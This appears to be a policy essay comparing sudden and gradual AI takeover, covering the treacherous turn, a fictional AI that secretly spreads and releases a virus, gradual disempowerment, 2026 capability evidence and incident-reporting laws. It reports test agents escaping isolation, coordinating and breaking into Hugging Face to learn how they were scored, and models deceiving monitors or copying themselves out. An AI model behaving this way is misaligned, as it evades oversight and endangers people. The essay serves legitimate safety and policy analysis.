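- Transfer of control is how quickly power would pass from people to AI systems once that had begun.
- Recognition is how soon anyone would notice.

An AI takeover could happen at a different speed from the growth in AI capability. Capability could double every few months while companies and governments took decades to hand over important decisions to AI. Capability could also grow slowly for years until one system became able to seize control and did so within a week.

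Whether people could respond depends mostly on transfer and recognition:

usable window = time from the start of the transfer to the point of no return − time from the start until someone recognises it

If someone sees a sign before the transfer starts, the second number is negative and the window is longer than the transfer. In the hypothetical cases below, a government needs 30 days to find and shut down an AI system in a sudden takeover, and five years to rewrite laws and retrain workers in a gradual one.

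| Takeover | Time to point of no return | When someone recognises it | Usable window | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, hidden until near the end | 30 days | Day 29 | 1 day | 30 |
| Sudden, with an early warning | 30 days | 335 days before it starts | 365 days | 0.08 |
| Gradual, noticed early | 20 years | Year 5 | 15 years | 0.33 |
| Gradual, noticed late | 20 years | Year 18 | 2 years | 2.5 |

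The length of a takeover doesn't by itself determine whether people have enough time to respond, since a month can be enough and twenty years can be too little. The formula leaves out capability growth, which limits how long people have to prepare. A more capable system might also take control faster and hide the takeover better.

### The case for a sudden takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed at which an AI would improve as a ratio:

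rate of improvement = effort put into improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it further

At first people do the research that improves AI, but once AI systems do most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. The end point is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Bostrom classifies the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a slow rise unlikely.

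The speed of a takeover depends mainly on whether the difficulty of improving AI grows faster than the effort put into it. Suppose the first major improvement takes six months. If each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, the tenth takes about a week and all ten take 19 months. If each instead takes 30 per cent longer than the last, the tenth takes more than five years and all ten take 21 years.

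Rapid improvement would cause a takeover only if the AI also had goals that people would oppose. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out the two premises that Bostrom and others usually rely on. One is that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The other is that almost any final goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off.

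An AI with such a goal would also have reason to hide it. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI cooperates while people can still stop it, then acts against them once they can't. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety, since a harmless system and a patient, hostile one would behave alike.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most forceful recent version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect the systems to end up with goals that nobody chose. They argue that developers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must work the first time on one strong enough to do so. In the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable secretly spreads beyond its maker's computers, gathers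 money and helpers, and releases an engineered virus, and people lose before they realize that an AI is working against them.

The step from intelligence to physical power is the hardest to assess. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone playing a far stronger chess opponent can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair answer about who would win, but it gives little indication of how long the game would last. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would have to keep those people alive until machines could replace them.

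For a takeover to come without any warning, every earlier AI system that was willing to try but too weak to succeed would also have to know it was too weak. If some overestimated their chances, they would try too early, and people would probably catch at least a few of them.

### The case for a gradual takeover

In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slower route, which he called "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure, and much of what people care about is hard to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and an investor's wealth might grow on paper while the investor loses any real control over it. For some time, people's lives improve along with the measures. When the two start to diverge, people need help to understand what has gone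 wrong, but the AI systems they would ask are pursuing the same flawed measures.

"What Failure Looks Like," by Paul Christiano, also describes how a gradual takeover can end abruptly. In the essay's second half, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems behave well in order to gain it. When a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster strains society, many of them fail people at the same time.

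In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they have needed people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI could do most of this more cheaply, each of these institutions could prosper while most people lost influence over it:

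- In the economy, companies that keep people in important jobs lose business to those that don't, and wages become a smaller share of income.
- In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read, watch and talk to, so ideas can spread without helping the people who hold them.
- A state that raises its taxes from AI companies and keeps order with machines has less to fear from a strike or a revolt.

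Each change makes the others more likely. Workers who have lost their jobs pay less tax and have less bargaining power, so politicians listen more to AI companies, which can then more easily change the rules in their favour.

People would still have votes, which might protect them even if they did little paid work. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, for example. But pensioners live among working people who expect to become pensioners themselves and who could bring the country to a halt by stopping work. Nobody knows how well voting rights would protect people if hardly any voters had that power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but give no evidence of how far it would go or how long it would take.

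Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The hypotheses also differ on the cause. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, which can reach almost every part of society and grows stronger with each step, so nothing brings it back under control. An accumulative one starts with many AI systems in different places. Each damages only some parts of society at first, but the disruptions interact, and each one leaves society less able to correct the next.

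Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and AI-assisted surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments struggle to cooperate because each is dealing with its own crises and broken infrastructure, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

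Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that today's societies depend on one another much more. Covid-19 showed this when it spread from one region and disrupted the whole world. That supports the claim that a crisis could become global, but not that the collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The accumulative hypothesis better explains how AI could make a catastrophe more likely, as slow threats make fast ones worse, than why nobody would ever rebuild.

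### The two pathways step by step

Chin divides each route into a hazard (the source of possible harm), an event and a consequence.

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A superintelligent AI | AI systems with general capabilities |
| Event | The AI makes biological weapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose autonomy |
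| Causes | A single AI system, acting competently | Many agents, with effects that feed back on one another |
| Where to intervene | Mainly before the system exists | Mainly as society adopts AI |
| Historical parallel | Chile's military coup of 1973 | The 2010 Flash Crash on the US stock market |

The sudden and gradual routes to an AI takeover differ from the first step. Many people would want to prevent a superintelligent AI that nobody could control, but companies and their customers are hoping for AI systems with general capabilities. At the second step, a sudden takeover would be unmistakable, whereas a gradual one might appear only in employment statistics that have several possible explanations. On the World Internet Conference's grid, a gradual loss of control would probably start under long-term monitoring.

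Comparing the two routes means comparing severity as well as speed, because extinction is worse than a loss of autonomy that people survive. The gradual route could also end in extinction, and Chin's version includes people who can no longer afford basic necessities, but extinction would take further steps.

The historical parallels show why sudden and gradual takeovers are hard to tell apart. In Chile, President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44 per cent of the vote in March 1973, up from 36 per cent in 1970, and the armed forces overthrew him six months later. Chin uses the coup to show how quickly an established system can lose control to a hidden opponent. Yet Allende had a warning in June, when a tank regiment tried to seize power and failed. He still did not know which officers to distrust, and in August he gave command of the army to Augusto Pinochet, whom he believed to be loyal.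 Less than three weeks later, Pinochet helped to lead the coup.

In the Flash Crash, American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered within half an hour. The market had taken years to come to rely on automated high-frequency trading, so the crash shows how a slow build-up can lead to a sudden failure. It is a poor example of losing control permanently, because an automatic five-second pause in trading one kind of futures contract helped to stop the fall, and prices rebounded.

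### Whether institutions would have time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect capability growth to matter much less than either side assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. The last step is slow because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and regulators and insurers have to decide what to accept. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

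AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or an air traffic control centre will not hand over its decisions to a model just because the model has done well on a benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect institutions to have years to find and correct problems. They think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, without first working out how to give AI the right goals.

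Slow diffusion is a strong argument that control would pass gradually to AI in hospitals, schools and government offices. The argument is weaker for the companies that build AI, which can use a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for customers or regulators. If recursive self-improvement happens, it will happen inside those companies first. Slow diffusion also limits only the control that people choose to hand over, and an AI system that broke into a network would not have to wait for the owner's approval.

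Competition could also make diffusion faster than it was for electricity. Factories had to install new machines to use electricity, whereas office software can be changed overnight, and AI systems may help companies reorganise. Even so, evidence from 2026 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the gap between what models can do in tests and what they do reliably at work is still large.

### What the evidence from 2026 measures

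Most of the new evidence is about capability growth. METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on tasks that people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

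The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That makes the early progress look less impressive, but recent models are well past the easier range.

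An AI that succeeds on a benchmark may still fail at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend in time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Extrapolating the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes on Google's. Comparing the same models narrows the gap to factors of 33 and 41.

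Part of the difference comes from the standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area. A model can finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still fail a fifth of its 15-minute tasks if it fails for reasons other than length. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

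The stricter standard may be the relevant one for a takeover. An AI that had to complete hundreds of steps in secret would need to be very reliable at each of them. If it succeeded at each step 99 per cent of the time and every failure exposed it, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps unnoticed. A less reliable AI would therefore be more likely to make a failed attempt that warned people.

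Models are also weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has clearly accelerated since 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, but says the acceleration may be smaller outside programming and mathematics. A takeover would require judgement about people and institutions as well as programming skill.

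### Whether AI progress is feeding on itself

The sudden view depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report the main finding that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

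Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers had conflated. Davidson sees strong new evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate new evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Continued acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The second link is the most doubtful, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and it is not growing any faster than before. Anthropic's doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times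 faster.

Forecasts of AI progress have become much faster within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of that scenario. All of them now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

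These forecasters published their previous update less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's work. They deserve credit for reporting this, but a model that missed by that much in three months is an unreliable guide to the next twelve, and it could be wrong in either direction.

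Almost none of this measures the transfer of control. The closest evidence is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that the company has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. At Anthropic, engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Nobody can read eight times as much code with the same care, so people may keep making the final decisions while understanding less and less of what they approve.

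### Warning events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together for several days. Investigators published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, after six days on site. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so this was not an attempt at a takeover. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

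The dates give a rough measure of how fast institutions respond. The independent account took four to eight weeks, and the lawsuit took three and a half to four and a half months. At METR's current rate, time horizons would have about doubled between the break-in and the lawsuit, and a lawsuit only begins a legal process. OpenAI itself acted sooner, and by late August it had set out steps to improve training, supervision and incident response (Mowshowitz, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026). Still, if a takeover left a usable window of 30 days, a response as slow as California's lawsuit would take at least 3.6 times as long as the window.

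The incident is evidence that people will see some trouble before a catastrophe. Agents incapable of taking over did something their developers had forbidden, and people found out. It is weaker evidence that a more capable system would also reveal itself. These agents were pursuing a result in a test and may have had no reason to wait, whereas the treacherous turn concerns an AI that can judge when waiting would serve its goals.

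Whether people heed a warning depends partly on what they already believed. Mowshowitz saw the July incident as exactly what researchers worried about AI had predicted. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology could see a familiar kind of security failure, which investigators explained and the company began to fix. Both readings fit the facts, so an event of this size is unlikely to settle the argument. Commercial pressure also works against caution. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. In the same weeks, METR found that his company was developing them twice as fast as a year before.

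Some responses to early warnings could make later ones less likely. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, it may have become safer, or it may have learned to recognise the tests. The number of incidents would fall either way.

### An unmarked point of no return

A gradual AI takeover may be less safe than it sounds, even if people seem able to stop it at any stage. The last stage at which they can stop it may come early, in a year that seems ordinary.

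Suppose a country puts AI systems in charge of its power, food distribution and hospitals. They do the job better than people, so nobody trains new specialists, and the number who could run these services by hand falls by 10 per cent a year. If the country needs at least half the original number to manage without AI, it loses that ability after about six and a half years. No accident happens at that point, and the services may be working better than ever. If people discover a serious problem in year eight, switching the systems off could kill more people than leaving them on. The country could still train new specialists, but only if it had enough time and teachers, and neither the systems nor the companies that profit from them resisted.

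People could lose political power in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have leverage while the economy and the state need them. They might lose most of that leverage years before they wanted to use it, even if elections continued throughout. The time until people felt the harm would then be a poor guide to how long they had left to act, as with a silent infection.

The gradual view can overstate this danger. Many transfers of control can be undone for a long time, and countries have reversed course on slow harms before, as they did with the gases that damaged the ozone layer. A government could also keep enough trained people in reserve, as armies do. The point of no return would pass unnoticed only if nobody were measuring the things that determine it.

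For capability growth, the most informative evidence for deciding between the sudden and gradual views would be the time between major improvements when a company's computing power stays roughly constant. Intervals that keep shrinking would support the view that a takeover would be sudden. That view would be weakened if the intervals lengthen as the remaining problems get harder, or if models stay weak at tasks that need judgement.

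Researchers could track the transfer of control by measuring how often people overrule an AI system's decisions and how long an organisation can work with the system turned off. A hospital or a bank could test this with an afternoon's drill. If most organisations could still work without their AI systems after years of heavy use, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If the drills became too dangerous to run, Kulveit and colleagues would have the better case, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. Kasirzadeh accepts that disruptions across a whole society are hard to track and calls for work on early warning signs and critical thresholds.

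Recognition is the hardest to test, because nobody can count the deceptions they have missed. Developers can plant known misbehaviour in a system and measure how long their monitors take to find it. They can also track how failed attempts at deception change as models improve. If the attempts grow more ambitious but remain clumsy and easy to catch, that would suggest that warnings will keep coming. A sudden drop in detected attempts would be harder to interpret, and would be reassuring only if researchers could confirm, by examining the model's internals, that its aims had changed.

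## Which measures work only against slow threats

A law written in response to a threat can help only if the threat leaves years to respond. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, in June 2025. The governor signed it in December and then negotiated amendments that became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 and a half months after the vote. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR now measures, AI time horizons would grow about 35-fold in that time.

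The table sorts protective measures by the time they need, with a real case for each.

| Measure | Time it needs | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Years or decades | Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs |
| New law | A year or more | The RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it |
| Lawsuit | Months to file, often years to finish | California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in |
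| New vaccine | Most of a year | Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the genome |
| Rebuilding | Days to years | Maersk took ten days to reinstall its computers after NotPetya |
| Learning from an incident | Weeks to months | METR published its account of the Hugging Face break-in four to eight weeks afterwards |
| Moving to a refuge | Minutes to days | Everyone in a survey of the 1991 Bangladesh cyclone who had reached a solid building survived |
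| Using a stockpile | Hours to days | Uganda had doses in storage and began a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak |
| Automatic shut-off | Microseconds to seconds | The Large Hadron Collider can detect a straying beam and remove it in about 360 microseconds |
| Hardening | None | Simmons found no deaths in Lake County's newer mobile homes in the 2007 tornadoes |
| Prevention | None | Slammer could not infect computers that already had Microsoft's patch |

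The first six measures are reactive. The treaty was slower than the table indicates because, as Chin notes, it entered into force only in 1989. There is no fixed number of days beyond which a measure works only against slow threats. A vaccine that takes 326 days is too late for an infection that doubles every three days but early enough for one that takes a decade to spread. However, none of the first six measures is likely to help against a threat that leaves only hours to respond.

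### Doing the slow work beforehand

A law becomes a standing defence if it is in force and has already changed what people build. The wind standards for mobile homes took years to write and adopt, but they take no time to work when a tornado strikes. A law that only lets a regulator investigate is not a standing defence, because the regulator still has to notice the problem, decide and act.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. This would shorten a response from years to perhaps months, which would help against a threat that gives months of warning but not against one that gives a day.

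Governments can also make some decisions in advance. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that if slowing AI development becomes necessary, governments should specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to respond if they cross one. Suppose a government has 15 days to stop a threat and needs five to detect it, 20 to decide what to do and five to act. Its response ratio is 30 ÷ 15, or 2. If it has already decided what to do, the ratio falls to 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, even with the same sensors and equipment.

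Governments that sign a treaty early can strengthen it later instead of negotiating a new one. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let them tighten its deadlines as the evidence grew. But a treaty can't stop a country that never joined, and inspectors may need months to catch a member that cheats.

Lawsuits are harder to use before a disaster, since a claim for damages normally requires that some harm has already occurred. The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful, but this works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most a tenth of the $1 trillion in damage it might cause, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to sue. Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to inspect the company beforehand, though insurers have limited funds too.

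Researchers can prepare much of a vaccine in advance, as the 100 Days Mission intends, but they can't stockpile a finished vaccine against an unknown virus. *The four pillars*, an essay on defence against biological weapons, describes how the Soviet weapons programme tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and to engineer plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. Because so many weapons are possible, the essay calls for defences that work against any pathogen. Its four pillars are rapid medicines, protective equipment, physical barriers with layers of sterilisation, and early-warning systems that aren't designed for a particular pathogen.

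A good respirator filters out even new viruses, so people can stockpile respirators before an outbreak. Respirators can also give slower measures time to work. In a wildfire pandemic, the equipment that Gopal and colleagues want for essential workers would keep society running, and once everyone had it, a country could eradicate the virus within its borders. A vaccine that would otherwise have arrived after society collapsed could then arrive in time to prevent the disease from returning.

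Rebuilding depends partly on what was stored beforehand. A company can keep a disconnected copy of its network records, which Maersk had only by luck, and power companies can buy spare transformers in advance. The spares still take time to install, so they shorten a blackout but don't prevent it.

Learning from an incident is the hardest measure to carry out in advance. People can run drills, plant faults and study smaller incidents, but these may differ from the real threat in important ways. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that judging AI companies after the fact fails "when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". The group wants outside experts to estimate the danger of a company's plans before the company carries them out.

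A disadvantage of standing defences is that someone has to pay for them every year. If a stockpile costs $1 billion a year and the threat comes once in 50 years on average, the stockpile costs $50 billion per use. A reactive measure that costs $10 billion when needed is much cheaper, so it may be the better choice against a slow threat, but it gives no protection against a fast one.

### What each purchase saves

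In the earlier example of two threats that differ only in speed, a response has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time for the slow threat and a 10 per cent chance for the fast one. The expected losses are therefore 2.8 million deaths from the slow threat and 9.2 million from the fast one.

Suppose a government can buy any of three improvements at the same price.

| Purchase | Expected deaths prevented, slow threat | Expected deaths prevented, fast threat |
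|---|---|---|
| Cut the probability of the threat by a tenth, from 10% to 9% | 0.28 million | 0.92 million |
| Raise the share of harm a timely response prevents from 80% to 90% | 0.90 million | 0.10 million |
| Raise the chance of responding in time by ten percentage points | 0.80 million | 0.80 million |

Prevention cuts the remaining loss by a tenth, so it saves more lives against the fast threat, where that loss is larger. A more effective response saves nine times as many lives against the slow threat, because it arrives in time nine times as often. The best purchase is therefore prevention for the fast threat, which saves 0.92 million lives, and a more effective response for the slow threat, which saves 0.90 million. These savings are practically equal, although the fast threat is more than three times as bad.

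The expected loss from a threat limits how much good anyone could do by working on it. For the slow threat, that limit is 2.8 million expected lives. Ranking risks by expected loss therefore helps researchers decide where to look for new measures, but it doesn't rank actions by what the next billion dollars would achieve. If prevention cost twice as much as a better treatment, it would save only 0.46 million lives for the same money, and the slow threat should get the money first.

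Leaving aside the third row of the table for now, a government with enough money for three purchases should cut the probability of the fast threat by a tenth, improve the response to the slow threat, and then cut the fast threat's remaining probability by another tenth. That saves 2.65 million lives (0.92 + 0.90 + 0.83 million). Spending everything on preventing the top-ranked threat would be only slightly worse, saving 2.49 million. Choosing the wrong measure is a much bigger mistake. A government that correctly ranked the fast threat first but bought a better treatment for it would save 0.10 million lives with a purchase that could have saved 0.92 million.

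Ten percentage points may be easy to gain against one threat and impossible against the other, so the third row may not be a safe choice for both. Suppose a government cuts its response time from 12 days to nine. If the window is about ten days, the response ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the measure starts to work. If the window is one day, the ratio falls from 12 to 9 and the measure still saves nobody. Money spent on speed therefore does the most good for threats with a ratio near 1. Prevention and hardening are better when the ratio is far above 1, and the response already arrives in time when it is far below 1.

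These comparisons depend on equal prices and known probabilities, which real governments don't have. Even without exact figures, a planner can see that a measure that takes a year can't reduce the harm from a threat that takes a week.

### Reporting deadlines for AI incidents

New AI laws set deadlines for reporting dangerous incidents to the government. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the RAISE Act, a company that develops frontier models must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one has. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must then tell a suitable authority,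 such as the police.

The EU's voluntary code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage. They have ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The table assumes that the authorities need two days after a report to decide and act, so it adds two days to each deadline. The windows are hypothetical and start when the company discovers the problem.

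| AI harm | Usable window | Ratio under New York's 72 hours | Ratio under the EU code | Ratio under California's 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | 1 day | 5 | 4 (two-day deadline) | 17 |
| Model copying itself to outside computers | 10 days | 0.5 | 0.7 (five-day deadline) | 1.7 |
| Gradual loss of control | 2 years | 0.01 | 0.02 (15-day deadline) | 0.02 |

On these assumptions, the difference between New York's deadline and California's matters only for threats with a window of five to 17 days. Both deadlines are too slow for the grid attack. If the attack put lives in immediate danger, the 24-hour rule would apply in both states, but one day to report and two to act would still give a ratio of 3. The company could act sooner than the authorities, and only it could switch the model off within minutes, so for fast harms its own preparations matter much more than the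 reporting deadline.

The deadlines also don't shorten the time before discovery. Intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. If a company also took 14 days to notice a rogue AI system, replacing a 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one would cut the time until the state heard about it from 29 days to 17.

The low ratios are misleading for gradual harm, which may never produce an incident to report. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through "a single incident". A million people who each lost a little influence over their government would not count, and neither would job losses spread over a decade.

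Even for sudden harms, most of the reports would come late. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three involve harm that has already happened:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
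- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and not in a test meant to provoke this.

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. The New York State Senate's text likewise covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an event like the July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it would go unreported unless it qualified as deception.

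The routine reports required by the laws are more useful against slow threats, because they are frequent enough to show a trend but not to catch a sudden jump. Large developers must send both states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. At METR's doubling time, AI time horizons grow by almost 80 per cent between summaries.

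Both states will also publish anonymised information about incidents once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Officials can share individual reports with other government bodies sooner, but the reports are exempt from public-records laws, so another developer might have to wait a year to learn about a failure it could have avoided. By then its models would be very different from those in the report.

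### A model of pacing AI development

If governments can't respond quickly enough to AI, they could try to slow it down. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to do this. The AI Futures Project then suggested four options: a temporary pause in improving the most advanced models; minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research (70 and 25 per cent in its example); a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research; and a limit on the risk each company may create, such as 1 per cent a month.

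AI Futures Project staff admit that 1 per cent a month is an enormous risk, but they think it might be hard to keep the risk even that low during very rapid progress. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when a government could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's example, in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, so the government can delay each stage of development by at most 12 months.

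The model measures danger by a hazard rate, which is the chance per month of catastrophe at a given moment, provided that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × share of danger that safety research has not removed

If the hazard over a period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

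At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the 18 months. (A rate can exceed 1. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 per cent.) Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 29 per cent over the first 15 months and, if people survive those, about 65 per cent over the last three. A government that waited until it saw serious danger would have very little time left.

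Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe each month from all companies combined. Without any safety research, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. At full speed, only 18 months are available, so the response ratio is 0.96 before the company does any other work. A 12-month delay lowers the ratio to 0.57.

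In one strategy that comes close to the best possible result, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, it can follow the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario.

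The customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of safety work at the start would be enough, and customers would still get some service afterwards. They would then lose 4.1 per cent over five years, and the risk of catastrophe would again be 8 per cent.

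Gan's results support starting a pause early. At the beginning, the current model is nearly harmless and almost all the danger lies ahead, so a month of safety research can reduce much of the total risk. Near the end, running the current model is itself dangerous, and research has less future danger to prevent. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that starts after month 15.9 raises the total risk.

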